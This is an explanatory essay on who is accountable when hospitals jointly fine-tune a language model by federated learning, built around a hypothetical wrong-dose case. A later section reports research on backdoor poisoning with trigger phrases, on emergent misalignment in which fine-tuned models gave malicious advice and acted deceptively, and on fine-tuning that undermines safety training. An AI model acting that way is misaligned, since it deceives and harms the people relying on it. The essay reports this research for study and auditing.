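# Who is accountable for the behaviour of an AI model that several institutions fine-tuned together

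## How several institutions fine-tune one model, and who controls what

In joint fine-tuning, several institutions adapt one existing AI model together, each using its own data. This suits hospitals because a single hospital rarely sees enough patients of every kind to train a reliable model, and privacy rules make it hard to share records with anyone else. Many parties help make the resulting model. A base-model supplier built the original model. A coordinator ran the joint training and released the resulting joint model. Contributing institutions supplied the data, and a deploying institution, often one of the contributors, uses the joint model in its daily work.

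If the joint model then harms a patient, each of these parties can blame another, often with some reason. Who is accountable depends partly on the law and partly on how the parties divided the work. Legal duties are tied to particular acts. The EU AI Act, for instance, distinguishes the provider who develops and releases a system from the deployer who uses it. Applying such rules requires knowing who did what during and after training.

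### Fine-tuning

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the supplier set by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. Developers usually assemble examples that each contain an instruction, an input and the desired output. For a model that drafts medication instructions for patients leaving hospital, the input might be the clinical notes and the list of prescriptions, and the desired output would be the instructions that hospital staff issued. Software compares the model's predictions with the desired output, computes an error called the "loss", and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right words.

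"Right" means only that the words match the example. If a record contains a dose that was too high for the patient, training pushes the model towards that dose as strongly as towards a correct one.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes more computing power than most hospitals have. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. For a table W, LoRA trains two thin tables, U and V, and the tuned model uses W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a U with 16 columns and a V with 16 rows have about 131,000 in total. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, with 8.03 billion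 parameters. They trained 41.9 million parameters, about 0.5 per cent of the total, and the training fit in the memory of a single consumer graphics card. A hospital that downloads such a model can retrain it without the supplier's involvement or knowledge.

### Pooled and federated training

Institutions that want to fine-tune a model together can pool their data by copying their records to one place, where a single team trains the model on all of them. That team can look at every record and compare the institutions. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that pooling is often infeasible in medicine because storage and computing costs are concentrated in one place, the parties may need many data-sharing agreements, and one security failure can expose all the data.

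In federated learning, each institution keeps its records, trains the model on them, and sends only the changes to the model to the coordinator, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), so that a model could improve from what people type without the company collecting the text.

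1. The coordinator sends the current model to the institutions. With LoRA only the adapter has to travel, because every institution already holds the frozen base model.
2. Each institution trains that model on its own records for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each institution sends back its update, the change that local training made to the parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the current model, which gives the next version.
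5. A new round starts from that version, and the cycle repeats until the coordinator ends it.

When hospitals train a model together, all of them have to take part in every round, because there are few of them and each holds a lot of data (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025, *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics*). When a model is trained on millions of phones, only a random selection takes part in each round.

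The average in step 4 gives more weight to institutions with more records. Let nₖ be the number of records at institution k and n the number at all institutions together. McMahan and colleagues then compute the next joint model as

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

where wₖ(t+1) stands for the parameters that institution k has reached after its local training in round t. The weights add up to 1, so one can equally write the new model as the old one plus the weighted average of the updates, with Δₖ for the update from institution k:

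w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks works much better when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full data than either network alone.

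Hospitals have good reason to join federated training. Li and colleagues tested their method on benchmark collections of clinical notes, scoring each model from 0 to 1. On the task of linking related medical terms in one site's notes, models tuned at a single site averaged 0.648, while the federated model of two sites scored 0.860. On the easier task of finding the terms, the federated model scored 0.850, almost as high as the 0.856 of a model trained on the sites' pooled notes. But when Li and colleagues added a third site, the scores on the same notes fell to 0.803 for the federated model and 0.840 for the pooled one. They suspect that the third site's different mix of terms and some faulty labels caused the drop. So a hospital can do its part well and still get a worse model for its own patients because of who else joined.

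A good average score can also hide a failure on rare cases. Ellrott and colleagues warn that if each site sees an event only once or twice, nobody can pool enough cases to learn from. This might well happen with patients who have poor kidney function and take a particular drug. Differences in how the sites record things are also hard to spot. Malpetti and colleagues say that putting the data into a common form is essential, but much harder when nobody may look at the others' records.

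Unless the parties decide otherwise, the method leaves little evidence of what each one contributed. McMahan and colleagues point out that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, and has no reason to store an update after applying it. This clearly improves privacy for people using phone keyboards, but hospitals trying to find out why a model went wrong lose the obvious records to check. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, has much the same effect.

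### Networks in 2025 and 2026

Several groups of hospitals now work this way. The Cancer AI Alliance links four US cancer centres, which began eight projects in October 2025 with data from more than 1 million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform*. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four centres, in Seattle, describes the projects as research on de-identified records. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four centres in 2026 to jointly tune the medical model MedGemma, using LoRA adapters, for research on matching cancer patients to clinical trials, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*. In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing the DataTools4Heart platform for research on real cardiology records, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

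### Five hospitals and one wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, five hospitals, A to E, want a model that drafts medication instructions for patients going home. A non-profit coordinator selects an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the hospitals fine-tune it by federated learning on 100,000 records.

| Hospital | Records | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.40 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.30 |
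| C | 15,000 | 0.15 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| E | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Hospital B starts using the joint model, which drafts discharge instructions for a patient with kidney disease. Such patients often need smaller doses than others because the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood. The instructions state the wrong dose, and the resulting loss is €1 million. Suspicion falls on hospital E's records, which nobody outside E has seen.

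E supplied only 5 per cent of the records, but it could still have contributed substantially to the error. Its share of the records sets the fraction of its update that enters the joint model, but the update itself can be any size. Suppose a parameter stands at 1.00 when a round begins, and after local training it stands at 1.02 at A, 1.01 at B, 1.00 at C, 0.99 at D and 1.40 at E. The weighted average is 1.03. E's update accounts for 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 of that 0.03 increase, or two thirds. If E's records were unusual, its update could be large in the parameters that matter for kidney patients, but it could also be negligible there. One parameter does not determine a dose, and the record counts alone cannot show how much E contributed to the error.

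Adapters mix the contributions further. Li and colleagues average all the U tables and all the V tables separately, then multiply the two averages. With five hospitals, the product has 25 terms, and 20 of them combine one hospital's U with another hospital's V, so no hospital computed those 20 from its own records.

The coordinator also decides how much weight each institution's update gets, and record counts are only one way to set it. Li and colleagues propose a variant in which the coordinator tests each update on a small set of notes, five in their example, and gives the better updates more weight. This can reduce the effect of poor data. But if none of the five notes concerned a kidney patient, an update harmful only to kidney patients could score well and gain weight. The coordinator in the invented case uses record counts.

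### Who controls which step

The parties make ten kinds of decision between when the base model is built and when the patient is discharged, and again when someone wants to correct the fault.

| Step | Who controls it | Where that control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier builds it; the coordinator selects it | The coordinator and the hospitals cannot redo the supplier's training |
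| Data selection | Each hospital, for its own records | The coordinator can set criteria but cannot see whether the records meet them |
| Cleaning | Each hospital | Nobody else can search the records for errors |
| Local training | Each hospital runs it, with the coordinator's code and settings | The coordinator sees at most the resulting update |
| Aggregation | The coordinator | The coordinator cannot inspect the data behind the updates |
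| Testing | The coordinator, before release; each hospital, on its own records | The coordinator has few patient records or none |
| Release | The coordinator | A hospital can refuse the joint model for itself but not for the others |
| Local settings | Hospital B, as the deploying institution | B can change the instructions and safeguards around the model but cannot examine the other hospitals' data |
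| Clinical use | Hospital B and its clinicians | They can check a draft against the patient's file but not against the training records |
| Later versions | The coordinator issues them; each hospital decides when to install them | If E corrects its records, B's patients benefit only after retraining, release and installation |

No party controls all ten. The supplier had finished its part before the five hospitals began. E selected and cleaned the records now under suspicion, but had no say in whether B's clinicians would check the drafts. Only B could compare the draft with the patient's kidney function. B could not have known what was in E's records, but it could have tested the joint model on its own kidney patients before using it.

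According to Fred Hutch, each centre in the Cancer AI Alliance trains the model on roughly 70 per cent of its records and tests it on the remaining 30 per cent. If the five hospitals did the same, E's test would probably miss a fault in E's records, because the same habits of prescribing or record-keeping would appear in both portions. A wrong dose that matched E's files would count as correct. Hospital A might catch the fault if it had enough kidney patients on the drug and looked at them separately. Somebody would have to require that check, most obviously the coordinator.

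Parties that share a step can disagree about who is in charge of it. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the early work of NCI's network, describes a "prime site" that sets up the network and is responsible for the joint model. But each of the other sites sets its own rules on access, privacy and outside code. If a hospital refuses code from the prime site, the prime site has to wait for the hospital's staff to make every change. If the hospital accepts the code, it runs software it did not write next to its patients' records. McWeeney and colleagues list the lack of shared accountability and decision-making across partner institutions as one of the gaps in current AI governance standards.

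Ellrott and colleagues advise recording which data and code went into each version of a model. Without such records, the parties may not be able to reconstruct how they made the version that drafted the patient's instructions.

One of the hospitals could coordinate the project. TechTarget reports that Fred Hutch does this for the Cancer AI Alliance. If hospital A took over from the non-profit, it would control aggregation and release as well as 40 per cent of the data. It still couldn't see E's records and would have no part in treating B's patient.

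## What it means to be accountable for a jointly made model

The supplier, the coordinator and the five hospitals each controlled some of the steps, but it is still unclear which of them has to explain the wrong dose to the patient at hospital B, or to someone acting for the patient. Much recent writing on accountability and AI starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, an inspectorate, a professional body or even a journalist. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress.

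An actor that gives an account but cannot face consequences is only supplying information. If hospital E publishes an account of how it cleaned its records, it becomes more transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody may question the account and E may face consequences for a bad answer. The coordinator could have that role if the hospitals had agreed to it. Hospital B treated the patient, so a court, a health inspectorate and a disciplinary tribunal might all want answers from B or its clinicians, each by its own standards. Bovens calls this "the problem of many eyes". B may have to answer to several forums for an error even though E does not have to answer to any forum for it.

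### Cause, blame, liability and duty

"Responsible" can also mean that someone caused a harm, deserves blame for it, must pay for it or has to prevent the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and a narrow interest in who must pay leads them to overlook the other senses. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom blame requires both causation and fault. On that view, a hospital cannot be to blame for a harm it did not help to cause. Otherwise, an institution can be responsible in one of the five senses but not another, as variations on the invented case show.

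| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The hospital's conduct helped to bring about the harm | E's records followed the dosing guidelines of their time. E's update helped to produce the wrong dose, but E did nothing wrong |
| Blame | The hospital helped to cause the harm through faulty conduct | E skipped checks it had promised to make, which led to the wrong dose. Nobody finds out, so E never has to explain itself |
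| Accountability | The hospital has to explain its conduct to a forum and may face consequences | The inspectorate asks B to justify using the joint model. B had tested it properly on kidney patients and found no problem, so B is not to blame |
| Legal liability | The law makes the hospital pay or suffer a penalty | A rule makes B pay the €1 million whether or not it was careless. B pays, and nobody asks for an explanation |
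| Forward-looking duty | The hospital has to prevent future harm | C's update had no effect on the dose, but C uses the same joint model. Once C hears of the error, it has to warn its clinicians |

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and observed that the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the decisions behind it. At hospital B the visible cause is the draft, and perhaps the clinician who approved it, but other people chose the records and the weights months earlier. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, add that a base model is already the work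 of many hands before anyone fine-tunes it.

Nissenbaum also worried that developers would excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs". Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because every model makes some errors. In their hypothetical example, a program detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, and its developers can call any particular mistake expected. The coordinator could make a similar excuse for the wrong dose. But an overall error rate does not explain why the errors fell on kidney patients, and somebody decided that the rate was good enough for release.

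Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people in one organisation contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each member by their own contribution. None fits the five hospitals easily. They are separate organisations with no common superior, since the coordinator runs the training but cannot give orders to hospital staff. If any hospital could be made to answer for the whole, hospital A could have to answer for hospital E's carelessness. Judging each hospital by its own contribution is the fairest approach, and Bovens considers it the most morally adequate, but it needs evidence that federated training may not leave behind. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) warn in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that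 a hospital with poor data may therefore escape responsibility, and that others then have less reason to take care.

### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a model, somebody may well be at fault, but it is hard to tell who. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible. In his view, people are responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine has a manual that describes what it will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. This division does not work for a learning machine because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour.

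Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to miss cancers very rarely, though this meant more false alarms. A false alarm can do a healthy person serious emotional and financial harm. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for that harm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

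The joint model is an easier case than the machines that worry Matthias most, which keep learning while people use them. It stays the same between releases, so the coordinator and hospital B can test the version B will use. B also has clinicians who can check each draft, whereas the cancer program was meant for places without an expert. But testing can't cover every patient, and nobody can read a neural network's parameters like a manual. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. By the same reasoning, a coordinator that knew it had tested few kidney patients, and released the model without saying so, would bear some responsibility.

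### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could combine these two problems into an argument that nobody answers for the wrong dose:

1. A party answers only for what it controlled and could foresee.
2. No party that contributed to the joint model controlled its behaviour or could foresee it.
3. So nobody answers for its behaviour.

Requiring control and foresight is reasonable when deciding who deserves blame, but accountability requires less. B can owe the inspectorate an explanation of how it tested the model even if no test would have prevented the error.

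Even blame does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm to this particular patient. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive should answer for a subordinate's mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. If E knew that nobody had checked its dosing records, and that the records would be used to train a model to write medication instructions, it could foresee enough to be blamed. Thompson also argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, so one should ask what they could realistically have done. E could have checked the records, left out those of its kidney patients or declined to join.

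A hospital might also object that the model would have made the same error without its records, because another hospital's records had the same fault. Thompson answers that if this excuse worked for one hospital, it would work for each of them, and nobody would be responsible. A hospital's conduct should therefore count as a cause if, in the absence of any other sufficient cause, the error would not have happened without it.

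Whether anyone had control depends largely on how the outcome is described. The coordinator controlled whether to test the joint model on kidney patients before release, and B controlled whether a clinician compared the draft with the patient's file, although no party controlled everything the model might write. Some faults were also foreseeable in a general way. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a first-year doctor may label the data at one hospital while several experienced people do it at another.

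Some errors may still occur that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, imagines a stampede that starts because an unusual number of pedestrians happen to meet in a town centre. People are hurt, but neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong. List concludes that there is no responsibility to assign, and mentions the view that such a case should not be called a "responsibility gap". Such cases are probably too rare to support the sceptic's argument. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have generally been too quick to infer that individuals are not responsible when they act jointly.

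### Replies to the sceptic

One reply is that each hospital is accountable for joining without safeguards. The hospitals may not have foreseen the wrong dose, but they knew they were helping to make a medical tool from records they couldn't inspect. They could have insisted on a test for kidney patients, or on a record of who contributed what. This reply works only if the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, and it doesn't settle how many safeguards are enough. E, with 5 per cent of the records, may also have had little power to demand them. And each hospital's fault may be small compared with the harm. Thompson accepts that the harm from a large organisational failure can exceed the sum of what individuals can fairly be blamed for.

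Thompson's own solution is to assign responsibility to a role before the next failure. The organisation appoints particular people to look for flaws in how it works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this task, everyone knows whom to blame, however many others contributed to the result. The five hospitals could appoint a reviewer who must test each version on kidney patients and can block its release. Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict. The coordinator's staff know the training best but may want to see the model released, while an outsider may not know where to look. The solution also doesn't help B's patient if nobody held the role when the error occurred.

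A single reviewer could also become a scapegoat. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) hope to avoid scapegoating by having the parties answer jointly for decisions made with AI, because each depends on what the others do and disclose. That again raises the question of who answers when they disagree.

A third reply treats the consortium as an agent in its own right. List develops this view from earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who used the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that an organised group can itself be responsible if it can form goals and judge its own choices as right or wrong,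 has reasonable access to the information it needs to do so, and controls what it does.

A consortium might meet these conditions if it has a board that sets standards for the data, reviews test results and decides on each release. If the hospitals only send updates to a server, they are closer to the pedestrians in the stampede. Access to information is the hardest condition to meet because nobody in the consortium can see all the records, although the board could order tests and reports from each hospital. List also warns that an unwelcome gap in individual responsibility does not prove that a group is responsible. Even if the consortium is responsible, its members, including those that took every care, will bear the cost of any penalty. Thompson sees this as a reason not to hold only the organisation responsible, though one can fine an organisation without first deciding whether it is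 a moral agent.

### Two harmless updates

A thought experiment shows the difference between these views more clearly than the case of hospital E's suspect records. Suppose the model at first leaves the dose blank and adds a reminder to check the patient's kidney function. Hospital C's records contain no reminders because a pharmacist there checks every kidney patient, so C's update trains the model to drop the reminder. Hospital D's records give the standard dose followed by a reminder, and D's update trains the model to fill in that dose.

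With either update alone, a clinician still checks the patient's kidney function, because C's leaves the dose blank for the clinician to work out and D's keeps the reminder. But suppose the joint model picks up both habits and writes the standard dose without a reminder. A busy clinician at B approves it, and a kidney patient takes too much. C and D both kept accurate records and followed the project's rules, and neither knew of the other's habits.

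Both updates caused the overdose, since it would not have happened if either had been missing. On Feinberg's account, neither hospital is to blame, because neither was at fault. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi discusses this kind of case, in which acts that are morally neutral by themselves combine to do harm. He proposes that everyone whose conduct helped cause the harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. The aim is to make people look out for dangerous combinations, so they have to know the rule in advance.

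| View | Who answers for the overdose |
|---|---|
| The sceptical argument | Nobody, if no party could have foreseen the combination |
| Floridi's default | C, D and every other party that helped to cause it, each in full, unless it can show that it should be an exception |
| Joining without safeguards | The parties that went ahead without a test of the combined model, if such a test would have revealed the danger |
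| Responsibility attached to a role | Whoever had the task of testing the combined model, or nobody if the parties never assigned it |
| The consortium as an agent | The consortium, if it is organised enough to have decided on the release |

Floridi illustrates the exceptions with two Dutch cases. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, and when a third joined them, the Supreme Court held in 1948 that all three were responsible, because each could easily have put things right. On one river, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up, the court held in 1931 that it alone was responsible, because the other three could not easily move. Hospitals C and D resemble the three boats, since neither could see or undo the other's update. But both updates went into the same average, so neither hospital can be singled out as the fourth boat was. If responsibility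 falls on whoever could most easily have put things right, the coordinator is the most likely candidate, because it had the combined model before release and could have withheld it from everyone.

Floridi concedes that full responsibility by default can seem unfair and make people too cautious. Some cyclists, for example, might never ride beside anyone again. A careful hospital might likewise stay out of joint training, and the model would then depend more on the records of less careful hospitals.

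## Whether a harmful behaviour can be traced to one institution

Judging each hospital by its own contribution requires knowing what that contribution was. In the invented case, an investigator would want to know whether hospital E's records led the joint model to state the wrong dose for hospital B's patient. The investigator could start with the updates that E sent during training, but the coordinator may never have been able to read them.

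### What secure aggregation hides

Hospitals have good reason to keep their updates secret, because an outsider who sees one can sometimes reconstruct examples from the data used to produce it (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, *VeilFL*, 2026). Hatherley and colleagues write that attacks to extract memorised patient data work best against institutions with small training sets. Hospital E, with only 5,000 records, would be the most exposed of the five.

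Secure aggregation adds a number called a mask to each update, so that the coordinator learns only the sum of the updates. Suppose three hospitals have computed changes of 2, 5 and −1 to one parameter, each already multiplied by the hospital's weight in the average. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Hospitals 1 and 2 agree on 4, hospitals 1 and 3 on 3, and hospitals 2 and 3 on 1.

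| Hospital | Update | Mask | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 + 1 = −3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 − 1 = −4 | −5 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Each secret number is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the sum is still 6. The 9 from hospital 1 could be an update of 2 plus a mask of 7, or an update of −20 plus a mask of 29. Real systems draw the masks from such a wide range that a masked update reveals practically nothing about the original.

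After an accident, the coordinator therefore cannot look up what E sent. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same conflict in tracing members who leak a model. The server cannot identify individual contributions under secure aggregation, and the paper concludes that full anonymity would let leakers go untraced.

### The double black box

Even an unmasked update is only a long list of numbers. Hatherley and colleagues argue that federated medical AI has a "double black box problem". The first part, which they call inference opacity, is that doctors cannot tell why a neural network produced a particular output from a patient's data. The second, federation opacity, is that the developers cannot examine or correct the records used to train the model, and each hospital can examine only its own.

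Developers who hold all the training data can search it for the examples that led to an error. Hatherley and colleagues think federated learning prevents this because it is designed to stop people from drawing conclusions about the data. If poor records from one hospital cause errors, the developers might have to withdraw the model from every hospital while they redesign it, because they cannot tell whose data caused the problem.

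The argument is convincing for an outsider looking for a particular patient's record. But an investigator who only wants to know which hospital was involved may not need the records if somebody kept the updates. E can also read its own files and could open them to an auditor. So how opaque the joint model is depends partly on what the parties agreed to store and disclose.

### What a small contribution can do

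E's update can affect the joint model more than its 5 per cent share of the records would suggest, as the one-parameter example showed. Hatherley and colleagues expect an update that differs greatly from the others to have little effect on the joint model, but experiments with deliberately corrupted data suggest that this is not a safe assumption.

The largest of these studies, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. To make the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, they added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the training text. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although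 the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

This experiment tested pretraining, the long initial training that a base-model supplier carries out. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what the five hospitals do. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase appeared, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success again depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, and adding clean data made little difference. The model behaved normally without the phrase, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the fault.

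In the five hospitals' 100,000 records, 250 would be a quarter of one per cent. But that figure comes from pretraining and one particular behaviour, so it is not a threshold for dosing errors. An unusual phrase is also a special case, because nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. If hospitals A to D have many kidney patients on the same drug, their records should move the model towards the right dose, but if E treats nearly all such patients, the other hospitals would have few records to counteract E's errors.

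Alber and colleagues also studied pretraining, in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put medical misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a training dataset. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A coordinator that relied on such tests would have seen no reason to stop the model's release.

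Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe the original finding, in which models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice and act deceptively. Researchers have since produced the effect with harmful medical advice, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7 per cent in one model with 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen datasets, notes that the rate depends on the data, the model and the training setup.

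Bad behaviour spreads to some prompts more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model tends to behave worse on prompts that lie closer to the training data in its internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. Askin and Nayak (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. An investigator who searched E's files only for kidney patients might therefore miss the records that mattered, such as faulty instructions for some other drug. However, the original experiment used only insecure code as training data, so it shows how far the effect of bad data can spread, but not what happens when 5 per cent of the examples are bad.

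Data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's safety training. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless-looking examples, selected for their likely effect on safety. More than 70 per cent of attempts to get around its safety training then succeeded, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the same data.

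In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model became significantly less safe during federated fine-tuning when a fifth of the participants were malicious, and a model from another family showed a similar trend. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that honest participants can also undo a model's safety training by contributing unfiltered data, which it calls "unintended data poisoning". E is one of five hospitals, but it has only a twentieth of the weight and no wish to do harm, so neither study establishes what effect its records had. Still, the two studies make it unreasonable to dismiss E as too small to investigate.

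### Retraining without hospital E

The most direct test is to repeat the joint training without E and see whether the wrong dose disappears. One comparison is not enough, because chance affects training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same data can give different outputs, for example because they saw the examples in a different order. An investigator therefore has to train many models with E's records and many without, and compare how often each group makes the error.

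Measuring the effect of a single example takes the most computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 pieces of text from a small language model's training data, one at a time. The model was trained 50 times for each removal and 50 times on the full data, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Many runs may be needed to detect any effect at all. In an experiment with a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of the effect of a single removal had almost no correlation with the measured result until the researchers averaged over many runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the effect of removing one example "highly noisy".

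Removing all 5,000 of E's records should have a much clearer effect. With 50 repetitions, testing E alone would take 100 training runs, and testing each of the five hospitals would take 300. If the wrong dose appeared in 40 of the 50 models trained with E's records and in 5 of the 50 trained without them, that would be strong evidence that the records made the error more likely. The 5 errors without E's records would also show that those records were not the only possible cause.

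If the error is just as common without E, E's records may have been harmless, or another hospital's records may have had the same fault. To find out which, the investigator has to leave out several hospitals at once. Five hospitals can form 31 training groups. Averaging each hospital's effect over such groups leads to the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint result. In the earlier case of two harmless updates, the test would point to both C and D.

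Retraining works even with secure aggregation, because the coordinator needs only the sum of the participants' updates. But it can weaken the secrecy of individual updates. In the example with three hospitals, the sum was 6. If hospital 3 stays out and the others send the same updates again, the sum is 7, and the coordinator can work out that hospital 3 had sent −1. Random differences between runs would make this calculation less accurate, but many repetitions would make it more accurate. Retraining also requires the hospitals to cooperate and to still have the records as they were at the time, including those that E may since have corrected.

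### Scoring records and updates

Influence estimates don't require retraining the model. Software compares the parameter changes that would make a training example more likely with those that would make the harmful output more likely. The example gets a high score if the two sets of changes point in the same direction.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They scored each example by how closely it matched the harmful answers that the misaligned model later gave to questions unrelated to code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for one model, but only 60.4 per cent of the time for another. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight powerful graphics processors. At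 that speed, the hospitals' 100,000 records would take less than seven minutes if they were of similar length.

Somebody still has to run the software on the patient records. Each hospital could do this in-house and report only the scores, but then the others would have to trust E to investigate itself. The scores also rank examples without showing what would have happened if E had left them out.

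If the coordinator has stored the updates, it can score whole institutions without seeing any records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, save the joint model and every participant's update at regular intervals. Once someone reports a wrong answer, they compute a score for each participant k:

sₖ = −Σₜ αₜ · gₜ · Δₖ,ₜ

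Here Δₖ,ₜ is the update from participant k in saved round t, αₜ is the size of the training step, and gₜ is the rate at which the loss on the wrong answer changes with each parameter. A positive score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. If a model has two parameters, the step size is 1 and g = (−2, 1), then an update of (0.40, 0.10) from E scores −(−0.80 + 0.10) = 0.70 for that round. An update of (0.02, 0.01) from A scores 0.03.

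Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, usually with 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious. In the main tests, it classified 95 to 100 per cent of participants correctly and wrongly flagged at most about 4 per cent of the innocent ones. The stored updates took up 3 to 22 gigabytes. For the medical adapter with 41.9 million parameters described earlier, storing five updates and the joint adapter would take about 1 gigabyte per saved round, at four bytes per number.

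An honest participant can also get a high score if many of its examples happen to have the answer that the model wrongly gave. Jia and colleagues therefore score every participant again on an ordinary input with the same answer. These honest participants score high on both inputs, while attackers score high only on the input they targeted. Without this comparison, the method flagged at least 10 per cent of the innocent participants as attackers in most tests. Even with it, Jia and colleagues say, the method cannot find the culprit when the wrong answer did not come from an attack. In their experiments they also scaled all updates to the same length, so the scores reflect an update's direction but not its size, and a court could not read them as shares of the loss.

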